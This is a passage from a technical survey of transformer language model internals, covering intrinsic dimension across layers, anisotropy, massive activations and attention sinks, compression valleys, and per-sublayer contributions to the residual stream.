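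| Abstract properties become readable | Probes for word order and sentence meaning come close to their best accuracy during the peak, while probes for sentence length get worse. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers also level off there |
| Better models peak earlier | The layer where the peak begins, relative to depth, has a rank correlation of 0.65 with surprisal (p = 0.01) |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so lower values mean better predictions. The last finding is the weakest because its 15 data points come from only five models and are not independent. A higher peak also correlated with lower surprisal, but the correlation (−0.46) was not statistically significant.

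The two papers seem to disagree about which layers represent meaning. Valeriani and colleagues place it in the valley after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues place it at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that part of the difference comes from the methods. States with the same label are nearest neighbours only if that label accounts for much of the distance between states. A probe needs just one direction that separates the labels, however much the states vary in other ways. When states represent many properties at once, a probe can therefore do well even if a neighbour test does badly.

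### Sublayers, and all the tokens of one prompt

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and estimated the dimension of the MLP outputs and the residual stream separately, at the last token. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, for vectors with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The dimension of the MLP outputs clearly rose and then fell across the layers. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly, as one would expect, since each layer adds its output to what is already there.

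They also applied the logit lens to the residual stream to find the layer at which it began to give the right answer. On science questions, accuracy jumped just after the dimension peaked. They take this to suggest that the model compresses its state shortly before selecting an answer, but stress that the evidence is a correlation. On arithmetic, accuracy in the larger Pythia models instead began to rise just after the dimension reached a low point. A low dimension in the last layer correlated with higher accuracy across all the models, but not among those that beat the baseline.

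Mabrok instead pooled the states at all token positions in the six models used for the curvature measurements, with about 1,800 states per layer from Wikipedia text. Outside the embedding layer, the TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, and the MLE estimates between 23.1 and 29.8. By the last layer, the MLE estimates had fallen to between 11 and 17. Mabrok considers the narrow range of the peaks remarkable, since the models' widths varied from 768 to 2,048. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) likewise reports about 20 to 25 dimensions for the paths that states follow during reasoning, regardless of subject or model size.

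The agreement may partly come from the estimators. Suppose 1,800 points fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. A smaller ball around the centre contains one point on average when its radius is 1,800^(−1/20) ≈ 0.69. The nearest neighbour of a central point is then about two thirds of the way to the edge, and even with a million points it would be about halfway. A sample this sparse contains little information about local structure. Because the estimators' bias grows with the true dimension, models whose representations differ in dimension could get similar estimates.

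Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated the dimension separately for each prompt from its tokens, using GRIDE on the second and fourth nearest neighbours. They tested 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each on four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers. Prompts with a higher dimension tended to have higher average surprisal, a correlation already present in early layers.

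The proposed explanation for this link starts from the output. A linear map turns the final states into logits, and when the logits vary in more dimensions, the softmax probabilities tend to be more spread out. This reasoning is about the last layer, so it doesn't by itself explain the correlation in early layers. A linear classifier given only one dimension estimate per layer still separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90 to 95 percent accuracy.

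Shuffling the tokens raised the peak dimension in these experiments but lowered the dimension in those of Cheng and colleagues. Both results can be right because these experiments measured the states of tokens within a single prompt, while Cheng and colleagues measured last-token states from many prompts. The tokens of a coherent prompt share a topic, which limits how much their states vary, and shuffling weakens this constraint. Across prompts, coherent text probably gives each last token a distinctive context, while a shuffled prompt adds little that the model can use. The correlations with surprisal also have opposite signs, but one was computed across prompts within a model and the other across combinations of models and corpora.

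### How the choice of words changes the estimate

The dimension also depends on the last words of the prompts. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) first compared prompts ending in a noun with prompts ending in a preposition. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different final words and the preposition sample only about 43. When each sample contained 25 final words with 400 prompts per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

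To find out why, they built eleven datasets of N = 10,000 prompts ending in nouns. The number of different nouns, n, ranged from 1 to 10,000, so each noun occurred m = N/n times, always in different contexts. GRIDE compared the neighbours at ranks K/2 and K. (Their K is the rank of the farther neighbour, so it corresponds to 2k in the formula above.) If states that end in the same noun form a cluster, a state has at most m − 1 neighbours from its own cluster, which leaves three cases:

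| Condition | Neighbours that GRIDE compares | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| K < m | Both can come from the same noun | How one noun's state varies with context (local regime) |
| K/2 < m ≤ K | The nearer can come from the same noun, the farther cannot | A mixture |
| m ≤ K/2 | Both come from other nouns | How the states of different nouns are arranged (global regime) |

The transition should therefore begin at n = N/K, or about 78 nouns for K = 128. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it predicted the transition at all six scales from 16 to 512, in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and with MLE in place of GRIDE.

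The number of prompts per word also explains the comparison between nouns and prepositions. With 10,000 prompts, each noun occurred about four times on average and each preposition about 230 times, so at K = 128 the estimate for nouns was mostly global and the one for prepositions mostly local. The matched samples had 400 prompts per word, so both estimates were local.

In the local regime, the estimate fell as the number of nouns increased, perhaps because having fewer prompts per noun left each cluster less thoroughly sampled. In the global regime, adding nouns raised the estimate until it levelled off. At K = 512, the profiles for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical.

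The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so this confound doesn't explain it. A sharper second peak, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact, appeared in the last layers when the dataset was at the transition. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a state's m − 1 nearest neighbours end in the same noun. In the last layers of the most diverse datasets, only 20 to 40 percent do, so the estimate switches from one regime to the other partway through the network.

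Ordinary text probably mixes the regimes. If "the" ends 5 percent of 10,000 random passages, it contributes 500 states, enough for a local estimate of dimension at most scales, while rare words contribute one or two. So the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues saw may partly reflect word clusters loosening, though they did not analyse the peaks further.

### Can a layer raise the dimension?

The objection of Schulte and Rügamer goes deeper than confounds. They start from a strict definition, the pointwise dimension at x:

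d(x) = lim log P(‖X − x‖ < r) / log r, as r → 0

On a d-dimensional surface with smooth density, the probability that a sample falls within distance r of a point x shrinks as rᵈ when r approaches zero. TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all try to estimate the exponent d.

The true dimension of the representations can't increase from layer to layer, because linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. A map f is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, so that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. Such a map sends every point within r of x to a point within Lr of f(x), so at least as much probability lies within Lr of f(x) as within r of x. If the probability within r of x shrinks as rᵈ, the probability around f(x) can't shrink any faster, because the factor L doesn't change the exponent. The dimension at f(x)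 is therefore at most d.

The estimates nevertheless rise in both language models and image classifiers. They also rise for images of a single class, so a union of manifolds with different dimensions doesn't explain the rise. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even with a consistent bias.

A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts of finite length, so each layer has only countably many reachable states. A countable set has dimension zero under this definition, so the true dimension of a language model's states is zero at every layer.

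They offer another explanation for the rising estimates. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers, which brings their ratios closer to 1. For example, if a state's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, the ratio is 1.1, and the estimate from this state alone is 1/ln 1.1 ≈ 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate nearly doubles, to 20.5. If both distances double, to 20 and 22, the ratio and the estimate stay the same.

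Schulte and Rügamer attribute the growing distances to the growing length of the vectors, but length can't fully explain the peak in estimated dimension. If every state became longer by the same factor and kept its direction, all distances would grow by that factor and the estimate would not change. Valeriani and colleagues also found the peak in averages of normalised states, where differences in length have largely disappeared.

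The rise requires something that adds similar amounts to small and large distances. Attention could do this by adding prompt-specific information to each state. If these additions are unrelated to each other and spread over many directions, they increase all squared distances by about the same amount. For example, adding 300 to 10² and 11² gives distances of 20 and about 20.5, which raises the estimate to about 39. States that have taken in more of their prompts differ from each other in more ways, so this kind of rise would reflect a property of the model.

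Schulte and Rügamer also compare the profile with von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. The two curves look very similar in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mainly reflect this spread. This is plausible because the samples are sparse. If even a point's nearest neighbours are most of the way across the point cloud, an estimator can detect little except the cloud's overall shape.

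### Does the theorem cover last-token states?

The theorem applies when the next state is a function of the previous state alone. An image classifier meets this condition if each whole layer is treated as a single vector, but a last-token state does not, because attention also adds information from earlier positions.

A Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension of the last-token states. Suppose each prompt has two positions with states (a, 0) and (0, b), where a and b vary independently across prompts. The last-token states lie on a line. If attention adds the first state to the second, the last-token states become (a, b) and fill a square, so their dimension rises from 1 to 2. The joint state of both positions has two dimensions before and after the layer, as the theorem requires.

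One dataset from Osman and colleagues provides an extreme case in a real model. All 10,000 prompts end in the same noun, and Qwen3-8B adds no position information to the residual stream, so the last-token states are identical before the first layer. A function gives the same output for the same input, so the differences between the states after that layer must come from the rest of the prompt.

Schulte and Rügamer's appendix addresses a different problem. Standard attention is Lipschitz on bounded sets but not over all possible inputs, so they restrict the theorem to bounded sets. This restriction matters little because normalisation keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but it doesn't add the missing positions. They mention in the main text that a state depends on earlier positions in the previous layer, but still treat rising last-token estimates as a violation of the theorem.

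| Point in the cloud | Does its previous value determine it? | Can its true dimension rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer of an image classifier | Yes | No |
| States at all positions of a prompt, as one long vector | Yes | No |
| Last-token state | No | Yes |
| Average over positions | No | Yes |
| Summary ("class") token of a vision transformer | No | Yes |

For the last three rows, the theorem shows only that the dimension can't exceed that of the whole input. Schulte and Rügamer propose that any reliable estimator should give values that never increase across layers. For last-token states, the true dimension may increase between layers, so this test could reject an accurate estimator.

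The theorem does apply to part of each layer, because the stream after an MLP is a function of the stream just before it at the same position. In models that run attention and the MLP in sequence, only attention can therefore raise the true dimension of last-token states. An experiment could estimate the dimension before and after every sublayer. A rise across attention could be genuine, but a rise across an MLP could not be a rise in pointwise dimension. The recordings of Joshi and colleagues don't settle this, because they cover the MLP's output and the stream after each layer but not the stream between the sublayers.

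### What an estimate means at a stated scale

The objection is still sound for image classifiers, where the theorem holds and the estimates rise anyway. This shows that the estimates can increase when the true dimension does not. The increase may still be meaningful, though, because the theorem is about the limit of vanishing distances and the estimators work at finite distances.

A line of length 1 can be stretched into a zigzag of 1,000 strokes that fills a square with sides of length 1. The map is Lipschitz, with L of about 1,000, and the zigzag is still one-dimensional. In a random sample of 10,000 points from it, however, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away, while adjacent strokes are only about 0.001 apart. Most nearest neighbours therefore lie on other strokes, and TwoNN would estimate a dimension of roughly 2, which is reasonable at that scale.

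The countability argument is correct, but it has a similar limit. If the true dimension of text states is zero at every layer, they trivially satisfy the first theorem, and there is no profile to estimate. The strict definition of dimension is not the useful one for language models. Under that definition, a fine grid of dots on a sheet of paper also has dimension zero, although at a coarser scale it is as two-dimensional as the sheet.

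A dimension estimate describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, for a particular set of states and range of neighbours. An estimate of 20 means that a ball must be about 3.5 percent wider to contain twice as many states. This is a real property of the cloud of states, and it can differ between layers, models or training stages. A comparison is fair if both estimates use the same number of samples, neighbour ranks, token position and variety of final words. Even careful studies don't always match these conditions. For Mistral on one corpus, for instance, Cheng and colleagues used k = 128 for normal text and k = 256 for shuffled text, because the estimates levelled off at different scales.

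The estimate is much less useful for judging edits. An estimate of 20 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates doesn't mean that only 20 directions are natural, because the 20 directions may differ from state to state and other kinds of text may add new ones. The estimate is also known to be biased low in high dimensions, so it can't determine how many tangent directions to keep.

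## How are size and variance distributed across directions from layer to layer?

Neighbour-based estimators describe a set of activations locally. Other measures use the whole set to describe how long the vectors are and how evenly their variance is spread across directions. In the middle layers of most decoder-only models, these measures can show almost all of the variance along a single direction. Much of this comes from one token, usually the first in the prompt, so the result depends heavily on how one prepares the data.

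### Measures of the whole cloud

The mean cosine similarity is the average of

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

over pairs of different activations. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an average well above zero means that the vectors crowd into a cone. Researchers call such a cloud anisotropic.

The other measures start from the covariance matrix C, the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all activations, where μ is their mean. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and pⱼ = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) is the share of the variance along direction j. The participation ratio (PR) and the spectral entropy H, also called von Neumann or matrix-based entropy, are

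PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR and exp(H) both equal k. Otherwise they give a soft count of the directions in use. Normalised entropy divides H by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Eigenvalues | Largest share | PR | H | exp(H) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 80% | 100/66 ≈ 1.52 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 0.58 |
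| 4, 3, 3 | 40% | 100/34 ≈ 2.94 | 1.09 | 2.97 | 0.99 |

Both clouds have rank 3, but the first is much closer to a line.

Many papers don't subtract the mean, so it counts as variance. For example, *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes entropy from the matrix of dot products between uncentred activations. A round cloud with variance 1 in each of three directions has a PR of 3, but if its centre lies √7 ≈ 2.65 from the origin along one of them, the uncentred eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The first row of the table could therefore describe either an elongated cloud or a round one far from the origin.

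Small samples also lower the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation which, if one records every coordinate, reduces to

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR(true)

If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 50 from a sample of 100 activations and about 99 from a sample of 10,000. The corrected estimator removes most of this bias by leaving out the products of an activation with itself. The approximation behind these figures assumes that the vectors have similar lengths, which is a poor assumption for language models if the sample includes first tokens.

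### Longer vectors in later layers

The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, and Heimersheim and Turner reported in 2023 that the growth is roughly exponential. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that every sublayer's output is added to the stream with the same weight, so each layer's share of the sum shrinks as the sum grows. The developers of the Kimi models call this dilution.

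How much the stream's growth weakens later layers depends on whether their outputs grow too. Suppose the stream starts at length 1 and each sublayer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. The first addition turns the stream by 45 degrees and the fortieth by only 9. If the stream instead grows by 5 percent per layer through perpendicular additions, each addition must be about 32 percent as long as the stream, and it turns the stream by about 18 degrees at any depth. Later layers then keep their influence, but early contributions shrink relative to the stream. After 40 layers, the length of an unaltered vector relative to the stream's is only about 14 percent of what it was at the start.

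If every vector in a layer grows by the same factor, the cosines, PR and entropy stay the same. These measures change when some tokens or coordinates grow much more than others.

### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019) found that the representations in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 are highly anisotropic, to a degree that varies by layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in transformer language models (recounted in Eliasof, 2026, *How Language Models Compress and Compare*).

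A single large coordinate can make activations look as if they lie in a narrow cone. Suppose 767 of a model's 768 coordinates vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, while the last one always equals 50. The cosine between two activations is then about 2,500 / (2,500 + 767) ≈ 0.77. Dropping the constant coordinate, or subtracting the mean, brings the cosine to about zero. A high mean cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model uses few directions. Scaling each vector to length 1 doesn't change the cosine, which already divides by length.

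### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some outliers are far larger and occur at only a few tokens. Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues described these "massive activations" in 2024. They are single coordinates a thousand or more times larger than typical ones, and they occur mostly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through the 64 sublayers of Llama 2 7B. The fourth sublayer, an MLP, writes the huge values, and the 62nd cancels them by writing values of the opposite sign. The sublayers in between typically write amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the huge values stay in the running total. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations appear in one layer instead of building up gradually.

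The MLP that writes massive activations produces an output of roughly λ(s·x)² in each affected coordinate, where x is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction that these coordinates share, and λ is a large constant specific to each coordinate. Doubling s·x therefore roughly quadruples the output. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and in the early layers this map pushes it towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun and colleagues found that over 98 percent of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first.

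The same tokens usually become attention sinks, meaning they receive a lot of attention regardless of their relevance. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7 percent of its attention on average and 83 percent in one layer. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. The value vector at a sink is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

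Normalisation connects the two phenomena. If a state has 4,096 coordinates, three of them at 1,000 and the rest at 1, RMSNorm rescales the large ones to about 37 and the others to about 0.04. The values that distinguished the token are now close to zero, and the large coordinates have almost the same ratios in all such tokens, so later sublayers receive nearly the same input from each. Their keys are therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that reliably match them.

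### One long vector can make a whole layer look compressed

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect massive activations to the drop in entropy that Skean and colleagues had found in middle layers. They compute the uncentred entropy over all token states of one prompt. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the first. Then the largest direction's share satisfies

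p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

The proof uses the fact that the largest uncentred eigenvalue is at least the sum of the squared projections onto any single direction. Along the first token's direction, that token contributes M and the rest contribute αR, so the eigenvalue's share of the total is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). If the other 999 tokens have length 1, this share is at least 91 percent when the first token has length 100, and at least 99.9 percent when it has length 1,000.

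In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the entropy fell at the layers where the first token's state became huge. Layer-to-layer changes in the entropy and in the length of that state had an average correlation of −0.9. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The first token's state stayed at most twice as long as those of the other tokens, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the outlier in several stages, so the team had to remove the contribution from every stage. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the states of the other tokens. In some cases, attention sinks remained after the compression had gone.

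This is convincing evidence about the cause of the low entropy, but it also makes the word "compression" misleading. The bound holds however the other tokens are arranged, and they may be as diverse as ever. To see how much depends on data preparation, start with 1,000 token states of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other. Then either make the first one 1,000 times longer, or add the same perpendicular offset of length 10 to all of them. The effective number of directions, exp(H), becomes:

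| Preparation | One very long token | Offset shared by all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Subtract the mean | 1.01 | 999 |
| Delete the first token | 999 | 1.13 |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | 1,000 | 1.13 |

Centring repairs the damage from an offset, and deleting the first token repairs the damage from a single long vector, but neither fixes the other problem. The mean cosine is 0.99 with the offset and 0 with the long vector. Some papers use "anisotropy" for a high mean cosine and some use it for p₁, but the mean cosine can be 0 when p₁ is close to 1. Real models probably combine both problems, and their content tokens are not perpendicular, so the repaired numbers would be lower.

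The table helps interpret Eliasof's results. In 14 models from four families, Eliasof subtracts the mean over a prompt's tokens, and exp(H) still falls to a minimum inside the network and rises again. A shared offset therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a long first-token vector could be. At the minimum, attention raises exp(H) and the MLP lowers it, as expected if an MLP writes the outlier. Skean and colleagues also found the strong drop only in the running total, while the outputs of attention and the MLP showed mild compression. A large vector written by one early sublayer would produce this difference.

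The states also keep their content. When Eliasof copied the states of one answer option from another prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the most compressed stage, the model switched to the copied option in about one in ten examples. Later sublayers also receive normalised copies of the states, in which the first token's state isn't longer than any other.

Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy of last-token states from many prompts can rise and then fall across layers, as the dimension estimates do, without dipping in the middle layers. This may be because these sets of states contain no first tokens.

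First tokens can also distort a test of whether an edited state is typical. Suppose one token in 1,000 has length 1,000 along a fixed direction and the rest have no component along it. The standard deviation along that direction is then about 32. Pushing an ordinary state of length 1 by 30 along it would count as a shift of less than one standard deviation, even though the result is far from every ordinary token. Fitting first tokens separately or excluding them from the covariance estimate avoids this problem.

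### Spikes and sinks in other designs

Massive activations and sinks occur together in most pretrained models, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads with a sink.

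| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Coordinate-wise squashing instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

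The second and third versions keep their sinks with much smaller outliers, and the last has enormous outliers but few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the overlap is a by-product of pre-norm design, and that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby text. This corrects the claim that sinks and compression are two effects of the same cause, at least as a general law. The proof still holds, because a long enough vector will always dominate the entropy.

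*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), by contrast, takes results from models with 160 and 290 million parameters as evidence that massive activations serve a function. The models recreated the first-token outlier inside a separate, protected channel for the answer, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made the outlier larger. Both findings can be true if the function is to provide a fixed reference point. The squashing model in the table also used the first token as a reference point, but without giving it a huge state.

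Newer designs change several of these conditions at once. The open-weight GPT-OSS models let each head put attention weight on no token, yet the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions still develop massive first-token states and low entropy. In Kimi K3, as Rizwan and colleagues describe it, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which has no softmax, and the other 24 use gated attention. The model replaces the plain running sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs, which should also limit dilution. Rizwan and colleagues tested these ingredients only in models of about one million parameters. Gating did not remove sinks in those models, although it does in large ones, so their experiments can't establish what happens in Kimi K3.

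### Why do middle layers make better embeddings?

An embedding here is a single vector that represents a whole text. Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, the bidirectional model BERT and the state-space model Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. They used 32 tasks, including classification, clustering, reranking and sentence similarity. In nearly every task some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the same tasks on larger decoder-only models. Performance peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the layers, where it was 10 to 20 percent higher than in early and late layers.

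To explain the advantage, Skean and colleagues compared three kinds of measure. Entropy, computed over the tokens of one prompt or over the average states of many prompts, is meant to capture compression. Curvature measures how sharply the path of states turns from token to token. With vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ for consecutive token states z, it is the average of

arccos(vₖ₊₁·vₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖))

On the curvature measure, a straight path scores 0 degrees, and unrelated states of equal length score about 120. Invariance measures test whether two copies of a text with different typos stay closer to each other than to other texts. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, all three kinds of measure were strongly associated with embedding scores, and curvature and two of the invariance measures had some of the strongest associations. This result comes from one model, and anything else that changes steadily towards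 the middle layers would show a similar association.

Curvature is useful here because first tokens hardly affect it. Subtracting the mean leaves every difference vₖ unchanged, and deleting the first token removes only one angle from the average. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that curvature in GPT-2 XL is lowest around layer 23 of 48, near the depth where it best predicts the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. So some property of ordinary tokens' paths does change in the middle layers.

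Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression itself helps, by discarding irrelevant detail, but three points count against this. Middle layers also performed best in BERT and Mamba, although BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's profile is fairly flat. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) finds that layer 10 of the genomic model Evo gives the best embeddings, while first-token norms surge and the spectrum collapses only at layer 11. And if low entropy mostly reflects one long vector, it can't show that the other tokens' representations have lost detail. The same caution applies to *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), which takes near-zero entropy in the middle of a constant-width model to mean that its token representations have collapsed.

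A simpler explanation is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token and so keep less information about the text as a whole. Image models offer some support. AIM, which predicts image patches in order, has an entropy valley and its best features in the middle, while four models with other training objectives keep improving up to the last layers. But two of the four, BEiT and MAE, fill in masked patches, and one might have expected their last layers to specialise too. The models that Sun and colleagues trained without large spikes would allow a direct test. If their middle layers still produce the best embeddings, the compressed band can't be the reason.

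## What does each sublayer contribute, and can layers be reordered or skipped?

Most of the measurements so far describe the residual stream as a whole, and a few large values can dominate them. Another approach is to take the stream apart. In a pre-norm model, the final stream h at a token position is exactly the sum of the embedding e and the output of every sublayer:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

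Here aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block in layer ℓ, and L is the number of layers. For a 32-layer model, the sum has 65 terms. The sum is exact, but different measures of how much each term matters can disagree.

### Credit after the final normalisation

If we hold the final rescaling factor 1/RMS(h) fixed, a token's logit is the sum of one contribution from each term. A term c contributes u·c / RMS(h), where u is the token's unembedding row with the final gains multiplied in, and h is the sum of the terms. But RMS(h) depends on all the terms.

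Suppose a two-coordinate stream h is the sum of an attention output (3, 0) and an MLP output (0, 4), and the token "Paris" has the unembedding row (1, 0). RMS(h) is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, so the logit for "Paris" is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.85, and attention gets all the credit. Without the MLP's term, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.41. The MLP therefore lowers the logit by 0.57 although its credit is zero. Removing attention's term lowers the logit by 0.85 with the MLP's term in place and by 1.41 without it. A sublayer can make the model less confident by lengthening the stream in a direction orthogonal to every unembedding row.

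Removing a sublayer from a running model also changes the input to every later sublayer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, combined several measures, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B. Below, Δₗ = aₗ + mₗ is the contribution of layer ℓ, hₗ is the stream it is added to, p is the list of next-token probabilities, and a prime marks values from a run that skips layer ℓ.

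| Measure | Formula | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length | ‖Δₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖ | Size of the contribution compared with the stream |
| Cosine | cos(Δₗ, hₗ) | Positive if the layer strengthens what is there, negative if it erases, near zero if it adds something new |
| Effect on a later layer k | ‖Δₖ − Δₖ′‖ / ‖Δₖ‖ | How much layer k depends on layer ℓ |
| Effect on the output | ‖p − p′‖ | How much the prediction depends on layer ℓ |

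On ten maths word problems, the relative length stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. At about the same depth, the cosine changed from mostly negative to positive, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as a change from erasing features to strengthening them. They caution that a layer that erases one feature while writing another would look like pure erasure. The stream's few very large coordinates could also affect the cosine's sign.

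Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed what later layers contributed, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. The late layers thus seem to refine the prediction at their own position and produce little that later positions use.

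The same paper also claims more broadly that deeper models don't use their depth for longer chains of reasoning. The models did not use deeper layers for questions with more steps. Linear maps from a shallow Qwen model to a deeper one also worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. The claim probably doesn't hold for every current model, since the Jacobian lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 working through the steps of a calculation in order across its layers.

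### Attention fills fewer directions than the MLP

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, centred the activations at each site and counted how many directions hold 99 percent of the variance. Attention outputs needed about 60 percent of the available directions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream needed more than 90 percent. The difference held across model families and datasets. Two other counts for Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, show a larger gap:

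| Vector | Singular values above 5% of the largest | Directions needed to recover 95% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1,174 | 25.0% |
| MLP output | 3,276 | 78.1% |
| Residual stream | 3,943 | 85.9% |

A singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along one principal direction. The last column shows how many of the strongest directions must be restored to undo 95 percent of the damage caused by setting the vector to zero.

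Wang and colleagues call their count an intrinsic dimension, but it measures linear, global dimension. Their figure of about 2,460 (60 percent of 4,096) is therefore not directly comparable to the estimates of around 20 that come from neighbour distances. The sample also seems to contain few first tokens, because many of their massive activations would make the largest singular value so big that few others could reach 5 percent of it.

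To find the cause, they split the variance of the attention output o = zW along a direction ê of length 1, where z is the joined output of all heads and W is the output matrix. With v = Wê and v̂ = v/‖v‖,

Var(o·ê) = ‖v‖² · Var(z·v̂)

The first factor depends on how strongly the output matrix transmits what the heads produce, and the second depends on what they produce. In the strongest directions, the variance depends mainly on the heads' output. In the weakest, it drops mainly because the matrix transmits very little. An intuitive explanation is that the heads overlap. In a standard design, the heads together have as many dimensions as the residual stream, so they could fill it only if no two heads wrote to the same directions.

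Attention outputs barely vary in some directions, which affects how researchers train sparse autoencoders. A randomly initialised feature often points in one of these directions and never activates. In an autoencoder with a million features, initialising the features within the directions that attention does use and switching to an optimiser suited to sparse updates cut the share of these dead features from 87 percent to below 1 percent. The low variance also affects which states count as typical, because a shift along one of these directions may be ordinary for the residual stream but very unusual for an attention output.

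### What the neurons of an MLP write

MLP outputs fill nearly all directions in the stream, as you'd expect given that an MLP usually has several times more neurons than the stream has coordinates. The dispute over polysemanticity is about whether the individual neurons mean anything.

Strong quantitative evidence supported the older view. Cammarata recounts that when Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, Cammarata estimates that about 7 percent of neuron signs have two related functions and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

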